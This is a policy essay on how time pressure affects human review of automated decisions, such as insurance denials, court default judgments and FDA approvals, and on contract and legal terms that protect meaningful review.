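In a small experiment that measured mistakes more directly, five radiologists each read 12 abdominal CT scans at their normal speed and 12 others, of similar difficulty, twice as fast. They missed something major in 6 of the 60 scans read at normal speed and in 16 of the 60 read quickly. Four of the five did worse when they hurried. With so few radiologists, the true effect could be much smaller or larger. People who always work at the faster pace might also get better at it.

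### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The most disputed evidence concerns the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since 1992 the agency has collected fees from drug companies and promised quick decisions in return. By 2008 it aimed to decide 90% of new drug applications within ten months, a percentile target much like those in vendors' contracts.

That year, the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to prove unsafe. The FDA found mistakes in their data, and Carpenter issued new figures. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that in the new figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved close to a deadline later received the FDA's most serious warning or left the market, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs.

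Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. Carpenter admitted that the original study had left out four or five warnings, so a few disputed cases could change the result noticeably. Difficult applications probably also take longer to review. If so, the drugs the FDA approved just before its deadline may have been riskier from the start, and more review time might not have made them safer.

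Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, re-examined the question using more years of data and more kinds of safety problem. They found that approvals piled up just before the deadline and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems later. They suspect the damage occurs at the end of the review, when staff should be working out a drug's warning label and how to manage its risks.

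In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reply that this analysis also contained errors and omitted obvious differences between the drugs. After correcting for both, they found the link "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was an FDA economist, so the agency had a stake in the answer, but the objection about omitted differences is serious.

*Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* (Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2006), an earlier comparison, found no significant difference in the rate of the most serious warnings between drugs approved before and after 1992. This is evidence against the view that deadlines made drugs less safe in general. Last-minute approvals could still have been worse, because the new fees also paid for more staff, which could have kept the average review just as good even if rushed reviews suffered. Janet Woodcock, the FDA's drug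 chief, denied that the agency rushed any approvals, telling CTV News that "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready".

The patent study deserves much more weight than the drug studies because it compares the same examiners on randomly assigned cases. But whichever side is right about the drugs, Carpenter and colleagues describe the same incentive that vendors with speed guarantees face, because people notice a missed deadline immediately but may not discover a bad decision for years.

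### Which way a hurried reviewer errs

Patent examiners grant more patents when they hurry because the law presumes that an application is valid, so an examiner who runs out of time to find a reason for rejection has to grant the patent. The nurse who reviews the stroke patient's case starts from a drafted denial, which stands if she runs out of time. The patent study therefore suggests that hurrying her would produce more denials.

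Courts that handle debt collection work more like the Patent Office. When someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which means winning without a trial. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County sends its staff as many as 30,000 of these requests a year to review. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) estimates from the hours available and the number of cases that staff attorneys average four minutes per case. In that time, an attorney has to check more than a dozen legal requirements in a file of about 55 pages.

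Trained law students re-examined 188 cases for Worledge and colleagues in which the court had granted the creditor's request. In 4% of them, the file had a defect that should have prevented the judgment, such as a debt too old to sue over. Another 10% should have led to a smaller judgment, and 32% had errors that the creditor should have corrected before judgment. In a random sample of 92 requests, six had defects serious enough for rejection, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on any of the grounds the students checked.

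If the 4% holds for all 30,000 requests, the court grants about 1,200 judgments a year that it should have refused. The estimate is based on only seven or eight cases, so the true rate could easily be half or double that. The students took 14.1 minutes per case, and at that pace the court would need about 5,000 more hours of work a year, or roughly three more full-time attorneys. If the extra time prevented half of the 1,200 judgments, each would take a little over eight hours to prevent. That seems like little work to keep someone from losing part of her wages to a debt that the creditor had no right to collect.

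It is less clear whether more time alone would prevent half of them. In a separate experiment, Worledge and colleagues gave other law students up to ten minutes per case, and those who worked without AI rejected 73% of the requests with the most serious defects. That is far better than the court's record, but the students also had 80 minutes of training and a checklist of the requirements, either of which could explain much of the difference.

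### Hurried people with AI advice

Unlike these experts, reviewers for insurers increasingly check drafts that software has written. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested people in that position in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate shown to them. In each round, they had limited time for half of the images.

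The AI made the experts more accurate overall and offset some of the harm from hurrying. But in about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's estimate. Time pressure didn't make these switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger, because the hurried experts moved further toward the AI's estimate.

Psychologists often measure this pull as the weight a person gives to advice:

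weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 40%, the AI suggests 60% and she settles on 50%, she has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a related statistical model, in which the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's own, and for more when time was short. More experienced experts relied on it less. An insurance reviewer usually can't choose a middle value, since she has to approve or deny, so a slightly stronger influence from the software could reverse her close decisions and leave most of the others unchanged.

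Other experiments suggest that the effect of time is less simple. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), people under time pressure decided faster, and about as accurately, when they saw the AI's advice before forming their own opinion. When the advice came afterwards, time pressure made them slightly more likely to follow wrong advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, by contrast describes an earlier experiment in which people with more time were more willing to change their minds and accept the AI's recommendation.

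Extra time doesn't necessarily make people more skeptical of the software. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people with more to lose took longer to decide but tended to follow wrong advice more often. The experiment varied the stakes and let people choose how long to take, so it can't show that the extra time caused the errors. Still, a buyer who pays for ten minutes of review instead of four can't be sure the reviewer will spend the extra six looking for mistakes.

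Most trials also ignore how people change as they get used to the software. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of the 274 randomized trials of algorithmic advice they reviewed addressed this change. A pathologist who judges 20 images may behave differently from a nurse on the last of 105 cases in her shift. After months of good advice, the nurse might stop checking, or she might have learned where the software tends to go wrong.

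In a recent experiment without human reviewers, Lijo had an AI model check AI-drafted business briefs, each containing nine figures. When the instructions understated the drafter's error rate by a factor of ten, the reviewing model checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, up from none. The result doesn't show how a nurse would behave, but it matters to vendors that use a second model to check the first, because the second check may depend heavily on how the vendor describes the first model's accuracy in its instructions.

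### Reviewers who add little

Defenders of automation can accept all of this and still argue that human review is not worthwhile, because reviewers are inconsistent even when they have time. Frakes and Wasserman cite earlier research in which the outcome of a patent application depended largely on which examiner was assigned to it. The law students who re-examined the Los Angeles cases had detailed guidelines and no court backlog, yet two of them would disagree in about one case in eight on whether the creditor had proved the date of the last payment and sued in time. Worledge and colleagues had to take a majority vote among three students to get answers they trusted.

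*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on software that predicts whether a defendant will miss court or commit another crime. A judge can notice things missing from the software's data, such as signs of remorse, but irrelevant details and tiredness can also sway her. Studies comparing judges with software have had mixed results. Judges often override the software's advice, and researchers know little about when this improves decisions.

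The Los Angeles experiment supports the argument most directly. Worledge and colleagues randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the Default Assistant, which recommends an answer on each legal requirement and links it to passages in the file. Students with the tool were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 26% less time.

The tool alone was also more accurate than the unaided students on all seven requirements. It ran on GPT-4.1, which OpenAI has long since surpassed, so a version built on a current model would probably have a larger lead. Students using the tool did better than the tool alone on six of the seven, but only by about one to three percentage points, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

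Reviewers can also do harm by objecting to valid claims. Of the 204 reviews that students did without the tool, 11 concerned requests with the most serious kind of defect. The students caught eight of these, but they also wrongly found such defects in about 35 of the other 193. Students with the tool caught nine and wrongly found such defects in about 17 requests. If the court had given unaided reviewers more time and the power to reject, most of their mistakes would have harmed creditors with valid claims.

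A small gain in accuracy can still be worth the extra time. In a court that receives 30,000 requests a year, a gain of one percentage point on a single requirement means 300 more correct decisions a year. People may also make different mistakes from the software, in which case each can catch some of the other's. In the experiment, students corrected most of the tool's wrong recommendations, though they followed some in cases they would probably have decided correctly alone.

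Medicine has long used a second expert to catch the first one's errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *Can double reading ever be viable in daily practice?* describes a study of 1,071 abdominal CT scans in which a second radiologist's reading led to clinically important changes in 14% of the reports. Geijer and Geijer (2018) point out in *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* that double reading takes up a lot of staff time and that radiologists disagree about its value.

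Two quick readings might be better than one slow one. In the experiment with five radiologists, a reader at double speed missed something major in about 27% of scans. If two such readers made their mistakes independently, both would miss the same finding about 7% of the time, compared with 10% for one reader who took the same total time. In practice, a finding that one radiologist misses is probably hard for the other to see too, so the advantage could disappear.

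How easily a reviewer can check an answer may matter as much as how long she has. The Default Assistant helped most where students would otherwise have had to search through many pages. They made 62% fewer errors and took 30% less time on the requirement to prove how much the debtor owed when the original lender wrote off the debt. Lijo's theory of checking similarly predicts that fewer errors get through when they are quicker to find. By contrast, a reviewer who knows that the AI has improved checks less, so about as many errors get through as before, at least until the AI is so accurate that checking is no longer worthwhile. A nurse with four minutes and links to the right pages of a hospital record might therefore do better than one with ten minutes and no links, though the Los Angeles experiment didn't make that comparison.

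### What waiting costs

The FDA's deadlines exist partly because patients were dying of diseases for which the agency had not yet approved a treatment. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that the deadlines could have done more good than harm if patients gained enough from getting drugs sooner. Studies of drug safety count the people hurt by hasty approvals but not those who died while a good drug was under review, who are much harder to identify.

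Government reports on insurance may count patients who appealed a wrong decision, but they usually leave out patients who got the right decision a week late. Patients in Washington state who waited weeks for steroid injections under WISeR were in pain during the wait, whether or not the vendor eventually made the right decision.

The delay a review causes can outweigh the errors it prevents. Suppose software approves 88 of every 100 requests for a nursing facility and drafts denials for the other 12, five of them wrongly. If reviewing all 100 holds up each decision by a day, patients wait an extra 100 days in total. If the review catches all five mistakes, and each would otherwise have taken six days to fix on appeal, it saves only 30 days. Reviewing just the 12 draft denials adds 12 days of waiting and saves the same 30.

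This assumes that everyone who is wrongly denied appeals and wins. In Medicare Advantage, patients appeal fewer than one in five denials of skilled nursing care, so about four of the five wrongly denied patients would probably never get it. Most people would accept a day's wait to avoid a one in 25 chance of never getting the care. A day is also a pessimistic estimate for a review, since even a careful one takes under an hour if a reviewer is free.

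In patent examination, for example, a longer review would add almost no delay, because an application can take several years and the examiner spends only 19 hours on it. Wasserman and Frakes (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, concluded that giving examiners more time would save more money than it cost. They estimated that doubling the time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million in legal costs, according to Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend new scholarship.

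They were answering Mark Lemley, a law professor who had argued that it is cheaper to let the courts weed out bad patents later. The same argument could be made for fixing wrong denials on appeal instead of preventing them, but it works only if the people harmed by a bad decision challenge it. A company facing a patent lawsuit usually has lawyers and a lot of money at stake, whereas most patients who receive a denial don't appeal.

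### Approving by machine, denying by hand

An obvious compromise is to let software approve requests and have people review every denial. Most patients then get an immediate answer, and reviewers can spend their time on the cases where a mistake would deprive a patient of care. Federal rules for WISeR and the internal policies of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers already work this way.

In 2025 a large group of US insurers pledged that by 2027 they would issue at least 80% of electronic prior authorization approvals in real time, provided the doctor has sent all the necessary records. They also said medical professionals would continue to review requests refused for clinical reasons.

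In 2025, Select Health approved 24,180 of its 26,005 non-urgent Medicaid requests. If software had instantly granted 80% of those approvals, 6,661 requests would have been left for people. A staff large enough to spend four minutes on every request could have spent more than 15 minutes on each of these. The pledge to approve requests faster could therefore make human review better. However, the 80% target would not discourage the insurer from keeping the four-minute reviews and cutting about three-quarters of its review hours instead.

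The target also provides little information about the patients who most need a person to review their requests. It counts only approvals, so an insurer could meet it while taking longer over every denial. An insurer could also raise its score by denying more of the slow, complicated requests, because denied requests aren't counted. It would be foolish to do this just for the score, but no one could detect it from the score alone.

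The progress figure that insurers cite most is the roughly 6.5 million prior authorizations they say they have eliminated. Removing the need for a request is probably better for patients than answering it quickly, but the figure doesn't show what share of the remaining approvals arrive in real time.

A reviewer who sees only drafted denials may come to treat denial as the normal answer. If nine drafts in ten are correct, she will be right 90% of the time by agreeing with every one. An insurer could counter this by mixing in some requests that the software would have approved, without telling her which they are. But the patients behind those requests would then wait for her review, so the insurer would lose some of the speed it had gained.

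### When a wrong approval does harm

The compromise assumes that a wrong approval is mostly harmless. That is close to true for a cheap blood test, where the insurer loses some money and the patient gives an unnecessary sample, but not for an implanted nerve stimulator, where the patient has unnecessary surgery. The painkiller Vioxx, which CTV News lists among drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline, left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

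A simple rule is to have a person review an approval when

*s* × *p* × *H* > *c* + *d*

where *p* is the chance that the approval is wrong, *H* is the harm if it is, *s* is the chance that the reviewer catches the mistake, *c* is the cost of the review and *d* is the cost of the delay. Here are three invented cases, all with an 80% chance that the reviewer catches a mistake:

| Approval | Chance it is wrong | Harm if wrong | Expected gain from review | Cost of review and delay |
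|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test | 5% | $50 | $2 | $10 |
| Nerve stimulator | 5% | $20,000 | $800 | $150 |
| Default judgment | 4% | $3,000 | $96 | $20 |

On these numbers, software should approve the blood test without human review, and a person should check the other two. The nerve stimulator would no longer need that check if the software were wrong less than about 1% of the time, or if waiting caused the patient much more pain than the table assumes.

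The rule counts harm to everyone, including people whose losses don't affect the decision-maker. In a debt case, the creditor gains from a wrong approval, the court loses nothing, and an absent defendant bears the whole loss. Only 6% of defendants in Los Angeles debt collection cases respond to the lawsuit. Reviewing only rejections would therefore protect the creditor, which already has a lawyer and can correct its paperwork and file again, and would leave the defendant with no protection except the software.

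Letting the software clear some requests might still be better than what the court does now. If it cleared three-quarters of them and the attorneys spent all their time on the rest, they would have 16 minutes for each flagged case instead of four. They would probably refuse more of the bad requests than they do today, when they refuse almost none. But the defendants whose cases the software wrongly cleared would lose even the four-minute check, and few of them would know there was a mistake to challenge. The court could find some of those mistakes by having attorneys re-examine a random sample of the cleared requests, though this would take a few minutes from each flagged case.

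## Contract terms that could protect review

A buyer that wants people to review denials carefully has to remove the vendor's reasons for rushing reviewers. No single contract term does this. For example, a clock stop frees reviewers from a ten-second target but doesn't make the vendor hire reviewers. Vendors can also game most of these terms, so each needs a safeguard.

### A separate clock for reviewed cases

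A target of 95% within ten seconds caps human review at 5% of cases. Two clocks would remove that limit:

> The ten-second clock stops when the software sends a case to a reviewer. The vendor decides 95% of these cases within two days of receiving them.

Without the two-day limit, the vendor could use the clock stop to hide delays. If its software failed for two hours while 150 cases an hour came in, the vendor could mark all 300 as "in review" and report none of them late, even if nobody opened the files for a week. The two-day limit runs from receipt, so it includes the time a case waits for a reviewer.

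Some buyers exclude escalated cases from the target, as NDPERS does for phone calls. That gives the vendor a reason to relabel late cases as escalated. If 1,500 of 20,000 cases are late, the vendor misses a 95% target. If it relabels 600 of them, only 900 of the remaining 19,400 are late, or 4.6%, and it meets the target. The buyer can prevent this by excluding only cases that the vendor escalated before the ten seconds ran out.

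A long review clock costs the vendor little but the patient more, so urgent cases need a shorter one.

### Time for reviewers

To give reviewers more time for each case, the contract has to regulate staffing:

> The vendor schedules at least one hour of reviewers' time for every six cases it sends to review.

A contract could require the vendor to pay for enough reviewer hours to average ten minutes per case. Reviewers could then spend one minute on an easy file and forty on a hard one. The vendor would also have less reason to rush them, because shorter reviews would not save it any wages.

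The vendor could still count managers or trainees as reviewers, but the buyer can check the count against payroll records and the log of who decided each case. The vendor could also avoid hiring reviewers by sending fewer cases to review, so the contract has to specify which cases a person must review, such as every full or partial denial.

A minimum review time works badly, though it looks simpler. If a reviewer can't sign a denial until ten minutes after opening the file, she can open five files at once, spend two minutes on each, and sign all five when the ten minutes are up. The log will show ten minutes for every case. An honest reviewer would have to take time away from hard cases. Without a minimum, a reviewer with 400 minutes for 40 cases could spend four minutes on each of 30 easy files and 28 minutes on each of ten hard ones, but with a ten-minute minimum she would have to spend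 exactly ten minutes on every file.

A very low minimum review time can be useful for flagging decisions that need a second review. If someone signs a medical denial within 30 seconds of opening the file, a second reviewer could decide the case again before the letter goes out. This rule would have sent Cigna's PxDx denials to a second reviewer.

The vendor can also undo a generous staffing rule by setting quotas for individual reviewers, so the contract needs a term like this:

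> The vendor does not use a reviewer's speed, or how often she agrees with the software, to decide her pay, promotion or discipline.

The vendor would still need average review times to plan its staffing, the reason Cigna gave for its dashboard, so the ban covers only how managers use them. A manager could still let reviewers know informally that slow work is unwelcome. To detect that, the buyer needs the right to see performance reviews and improvement plans and to interview reviewers without their managers present. It can ask for these rights before it signs.

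Managers would lose a simple way to deal with reviewers who do very little work. They could instead judge reviewers by the quality of their decisions, but only if someone measures that quality.

### Paying for review

Resolution-based pricing penalizes review, and a buyer can remove that penalty by paying the same fee whether or not a person steps in. But a vendor that employs the reviewers still bears their cost. If the vendor earns $2 per case and a review costs $10, it loses $8 on every case it escalates. Intercom can accept the same fee for a planned handoff partly because the buyer's staff do the remaining work.

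Under a better term, the customer would pay the same fee for every decision and reimburse the cost of review separately. The reimbursement should not exceed what the reviewers cost, because a vendor that charged $10 for a review costing $8 would make $2 on each unnecessary review.

Buyers can also put money at risk for accuracy, as some public health plans do. To protect review, though, they have to measure wrong denials as well as payment errors:

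> The vendor loses $10 for each late case and $60 for each wrong denial.

Equal penalties for late decisions and wrong denials would still give the vendor a reason to rush, because rushing a case to meet the deadline always avoids the late penalty but only sometimes causes a wrong denial. Suppose each penalty is $10 and rushing causes a wrong denial one time in five. For each rushed case, the vendor avoids a $10 late penalty and pays an average of $2 for wrong denials, so it gains $8. Rushing would lose the vendor money only if the penalty for a wrong denial were more than $50.

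The vendor could avoid wrong denials by approving everything. The buyer therefore has to check approvals too, which its ordinary payment audit can do.

Another option is to take back the vendor's fee when someone overturns a decision, as WISeR does. This penalty is strong only if the fee is large. A vendor paid $5 per case would lose $5 for each overturned denial, and if patients got one in five wrong denials overturned, a wrong denial would cost it $1 on average. The vendor would also have a reason to make appeals difficult, or to uphold its own denials if it decided the first appeal.

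To limit this, the buyer should have someone other than the vendor decide appeals, and should charge the vendor for errors that auditors find as well as those that patients contest. The vendor should not have to pay when the deciding evidence arrived after its decision, since it would then be paying for paperwork the hospital failed to send in time.

### Re-deciding a random sample

Accuracy penalties depend on someone finding the errors, including those that nobody appealed:

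> Each quarter, independent auditors chosen by the buyer re-decide a random sample of denials, using the evidence the vendor had at the time.

The auditors should draw the sample after the decisions are final, so that the vendor can't take extra care with the cases they will check. They should reach their own answers before seeing the vendor's, which could influence them. Auditors can disagree, as the Los Angeles law students did, so two should decide each file and a third should settle any disagreement.

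The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) let a public body audit the supplier once a calendar year and after any substantial modification to the system. The public body can hire an independent auditor, interview the supplier's staff and publish the conclusions. The supplier must fix any defects by a deadline that the public body sets. The public body pays for the auditor, and it pays the supplier a reasonable fee for its costs unless the audit finds a breach. But a mistake could go undetected for most of a year between audits, and the clauses don't require the auditor to re-decide any cases.

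*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum known as M-25-22, requires US federal agencies to have contracts that let them evaluate an AI system regularly, for example every quarter. An agency that runs an independent evaluation must use its own test data, which the vendor should not be able to see. This is a good rule for testing software, but a vendor could pass the test even if its reviewers spent only ten seconds on each denial.

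### Testing the reviewers

Planted errors test reviewers more directly:

> Each quarter, the buyer adds 100 altered files to the reviewers' queues. The vendor does not know which files they are.

If reviewers catch 80 of the 100 errors in the test files, the buyer can estimate their catch rate to within about eight percentage points. A vendor whose pay depended on the results might try to recognize the test files, for example by looking for patients with no earlier claims. The buyer can make the files harder to spot by altering old cases whose correct answer is known and spreading them over the quarter. It could also keep the results separate from payment and use them only to decide when reviewers need training or more time.

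The errors should vary in difficulty. A wrong name on the first page is easy to notice, while evidence that the software overlooked is much harder to find. The buyer should also include unaltered files, because a reviewer who objected to every draft would catch all the errors.

Logs can show when a reviewer opened a case, which documents she looked at and what she changed. They are most useful for proving that a review did not happen. If a denial depended on an MRI report that the reviewer never opened, she can't have considered it. But a reviewer who knows about the log can click through every page without reading. The same data would let the vendor enforce the individual quotas that the contract forbids. The buyer could limit that risk by giving detailed logs to the auditors and only team averages to managers.

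### Stopping the software

If wrong denials become common, the buyer needs to be able to stop the software before the next annual review:

> If auditors find that more than 7.5% of sampled denials were wrong, the software stops drafting denials until it passes a new test. Late penalties do not apply during this time.

Without the second sentence, the vendor would pay late penalties for following the first. Stopping only part of the system also helps. If software handles 20,000 cases a month and sends 2,400 to people, reviewing those 2,400 at ten minutes each takes 400 hours. Reviewing all 20,000 by hand would take over 3,300 hours, and few vendors could find that many reviewers on short notice. If the software kept approving cases and only stopped drafting denials, reviewers would decide the 2,400 from the case files. They would probably need more than ten minutes per case, but the vendor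 would not need eight times as many reviewers.

The vendor may dispute the auditors' figure to delay a suspension. The contract can prevent the delay by making the suspension take effect immediately and settling any dispute afterwards. Vought encourages agencies to require a milder remedy as well, which is to go back to a system's previous version if a new one fails to meet performance standards.

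### What the model contracts cover

Governments have published model contract terms for buying AI. These mainly cover whether people can intervene, with much less on whether reviewers have enough time to decide when to intervene.

The European Commission's clauses follow the oversight rules in Article 14 of the AI Act, including the power to "disregard, override or reverse the output". They too set no minimum review time, and they don't limit workload. One likely reason is that they cover a supplier selling software to a public body, whose own staff then oversee it. They fit less well when the vendor also employs the reviewers.

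A public body could add staffing rules to the optional annex on oversight measures, which the European Commission left blank, along with the annex on accuracy levels. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the supplier can't charge extra for the work the clauses require, so a bidder that plans careful oversight has to include the cost in its price and risks losing to a cheaper rival.

The EU's model contractual clauses for AI procurement are voluntary. One version covers high-risk AI and a lighter version covers everything else, according to Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*. The lighter version also addresses human oversight, according to the OECD's *Model Contractual Clauses for the Public Procurement of Non-High-Risk AI* (2026). In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells criticized the 2023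 draft because most purchases seemed likely to fall under the lighter version, and public bodies might choose it to avoid the stricter terms.

In the US, M-25-22 requires contracts for high-impact AI to follow the safeguards in a companion memorandum, M-25-21. High-impact AI includes AI that is the main basis for decisions about insurance or government services. The safeguards include human oversight "suitable" for high-impact uses and, where appropriate, a timely human review for people who contest a decision. Neither memorandum limits caseloads, but Vought warns agencies to consider whether performance incentives are "correctly tied to desired business and mission outcomes", which is good advice for anyone writing a speed guarantee.

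M-25-22 doesn't cover AI that a contractor chooses to use when the contract doesn't call for it. An agency that hired a company to decide claims, in a contract that doesn't mention software, might therefore get none of these protections. Under the memorandum, agencies should consider requiring vendors to disclose such use.

Later federal changes have mostly concerned other risks. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) required agencies to update their policies by March 2026 so that contracts for large language models address truthfulness and political neutrality. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, went further in a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause would require vendors to provide "a means for the Government to implement human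 oversight" and would let the government suspend a system for poor performance. The system would also have to summarize its steps and link to its sources, which could make a short review more useful, as in the Los Angeles experiment.

In June, GSA narrowed the clause to contracts in which a language model processes government data, according to the law firm PilieroMazza. The agency issued the policy on October 1, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on October 19 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

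Australia's model terms put more emphasis on stopping a system. The law firm Johnson Winter Slattery (2025) says they require a "circuit breaker" that can interrupt the AI immediately, as well as human oversight, testing and monitoring. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* says the seller must design the system with human oversight in mind. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI CONTRACT Template (Cloud version)* also requires sellers to "meet or exceed any Service Levels", which the buyer fills in. A buyer could set a ten-second target in one part of the contract and require human oversight in another without noticing that they conflict.

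Little evidence shows which of these terms work. GAO found that the US agencies it examined were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

### What AI developers require

A vendor that builds on another company's AI model also has to follow that company's usage policy, which can require human review even if neither the buyer nor the vendor wants it.

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed review terms. Before anyone acts on a recommendation from its models about an insurance claim or prior authorization, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" it and have the authority to change it. The company using the model must also tell the affected person that AI was involved. Where the law allows, software can pay a claim or approve clinician-ordered care without human review, but denials and partial approvals still require it.

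OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit automating high-stakes actions "without human review" in areas that include insurance and medicine. They have no general exception for favorable decisions, so read literally, they might require a person to check even an automatic approval of the stroke patient's rehabilitation, though OpenAI can grant exceptions to particular partners. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* covers only decisions that harm people's rights and requires "human supervision", which might not require a person to look at each case.

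| Model | Main oversight term | Review time or workload |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | People can override or stop the system | None set; buyers can add measures |
| Vought (M-25-22) | Regular testing and monitoring | None set |
| GSA draft | A means of oversight; right to suspend use | None set |
| Digital Transformation Agency | Human oversight and a circuit breaker | No clause heading mentions either |
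| Anthropic | Qualified person reviews high-risk recommendations | None set |
| OpenAI | Human review of high-stakes actions | None set |
| Google | Human supervision of harmful decisions | None set in this rule |

Of these, Anthropic's wording comes closest to addressing time, because a person can't meaningfully review a 100-page record in ten seconds. A vendor that used Anthropic's models and promised denials within ten seconds would probably have to break either that promise or the policy.

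But Anthropic would find it hard to tell. It can monitor how customers use its models and suspend their access, but it doesn't see how long a nurse spends on a file. The policy also exempts internal summaries that aren't the final recommendation, so a vendor could have the model summarize the stroke patient's record, leave out the physiotherapist's note, and argue that the nurse made the recommendation herself.

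Government buyers may have more freedom. GSA's draft prohibited AI systems from refusing requests because of a company's "discretionary policies" and overrode conflicting commercial terms. An agency might have used this clause to set aside a developer's human review rule, although M-25-21 would still have required oversight of high-impact uses. Anthropic's policy lets the company agree to special terms with some government customers if it considers the remaining safeguards adequate.

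### An example contract

An insurer could combine these terms in a contract with a vendor that handles 20,000 claims a month, all for treatment patients have already had. The vendor's software approves 17,600 of them and sends the other 2,400 to reviewers as draft denials. The main terms might be:

1. Within one minute of receiving a complete claim, the software approves it in full or sends it to a reviewer. The vendor loses $1 for each claim that takes longer.
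2. A reviewer decides each of the other claims within three days of receipt. The vendor loses $10 for each day a claim is late.
3. Only a reviewer who has the authority to approve a claim can deny any part of it. The vendor schedules one hour of reviewers' time for every five claims it sends them and sets no individual targets for speed or agreement with the software.
4. The insurer pays $1.50 for every claim, whoever decides it, plus $60 for each hour of review, which is what the reviewers cost.
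5. Each quarter, independent auditors re-decide 400 randomly chosen denials. The vendor loses $60 for each wrong denial that the sample implies among all the quarter's denials.
6. If at least 30 of the 400 were wrong, the software stops drafting denials until it passes a new test, and late penalties stop too.
7. The insurer pays the wrongly denied claims that the auditors find and has reviewers re-decide similar ones.

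The staffing rule requires 480 hours of review a month. If reviews average ten minutes, they take 400 of those hours, so the reviewers have some spare time for busy days and should rarely miss the three-day limit. The insurer pays $58,800 a month, or $176,400 a quarter.

The auditors check 400 denials because a smaller sample would often produce the wrong result. In this table, the suspension rule applies when about 7.5% of the sampled denials are wrong. Each audited file costs $42.50 on average, which covers two auditors for 20 minutes each at $1 a minute and a third auditor for one file in eight.

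| Denials audited | Chance of suspension if 5% are wrong | Chance of suspension if 10% are wrong | Cost per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13% | 79% | $4,250 |
| 200 | 8% | 91% | $8,500 |
| 400 | 2% | 96% | $17,000 |

If each check covered 100 files, a vendor with a 5% error rate would face suspension by chance about once every two years, and a vendor with a 10% error rate would avoid suspension in one quarter out of five. Checking 800 files would cost another $17,000 and prevent few further mistakes.

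If reviewers reverse 600 of the 7,200 draft denials in a quarter, 6,600 denials go out. At a 5% error rate, about 330 of them are wrong, and the vendor loses $19,800. By chance, the loss could be about $8,500 higher or lower, but the differences should roughly even out over several years. The vendor would add the expected penalties to its price. If 3% of the reviewed claims were one day late, it would lose another $2,160.

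Accuracy penalties alone would not protect the reviewers' time. A vendor that billed for all the review hours but provided only half of them would keep $43,200 a quarter. At $60 per wrong denial, the penalties would cancel that gain only if the vendor caused 720 more wrong denials, so the insurer also needs to check the payroll. The vendor could still profit from rushing reviews if this caused a wrong denial in fewer than one rushed case in six. The planted errors would help the insurer find out whether that was so, and it could then raise the penalty.

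Review and auditing together cost about $103,400 a quarter. If all 600 reversals are correct, and those claims would otherwise have gone unpaid, the insurer spends about $172 for each wrongful denial it prevents. That would be worth spending when the claim is for a $2,000 scan, but for a $50 blood test it would cost the insurer less to pay the claim without review.

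## What the law requires when both parties prefer speed

A contract protects human review only if the buyer wants it to, and a buyer that saves money through less review and more denials may not. Unless the law sets a minimum level of review, the buyer and the vendor can agree on less than the patient needs.

### Competition between bidders

A vendor that wants to review carefully may lose the work to one that doesn't. Suppose two vendors bid to decide 20,000 requests a month, and each expects its software to draft 2,400 denials. One plans to spend ten minutes reviewing each draft, and the other plans to spend two. If review costs $1 a minute, the careful vendor has to charge $19,200 more a month, or 96 cents more per request. A buyer that compares only price and turnaround time will choose the faster reviewer, and the careful vendor will probably plan for two minutes in its next bid.

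If the law required every vendor to spend ten minutes, both bids would include the $19,200 and neither vendor would lose the contract for being careful. But the law also has to make cheating unprofitable. The hasty vendor would save $230,400 a year by ignoring the rule, so if regulators had a one in twenty chance of catching it each year, the penalty would have to exceed $4.6 million.

### What the affected person can enforce

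If the contract promises that a doctor will read every denial and the vendor breaks that promise, the patient usually can't sue over it. American courts let an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties intended to give her that right, and it isn't enough that she would have benefited. In *H.R. Moch Co. v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), a water company had promised a city enough pressure at its fire hydrants. A warehouse burned down when the pressure failed, and New York's highest court held that the owner had no claim.

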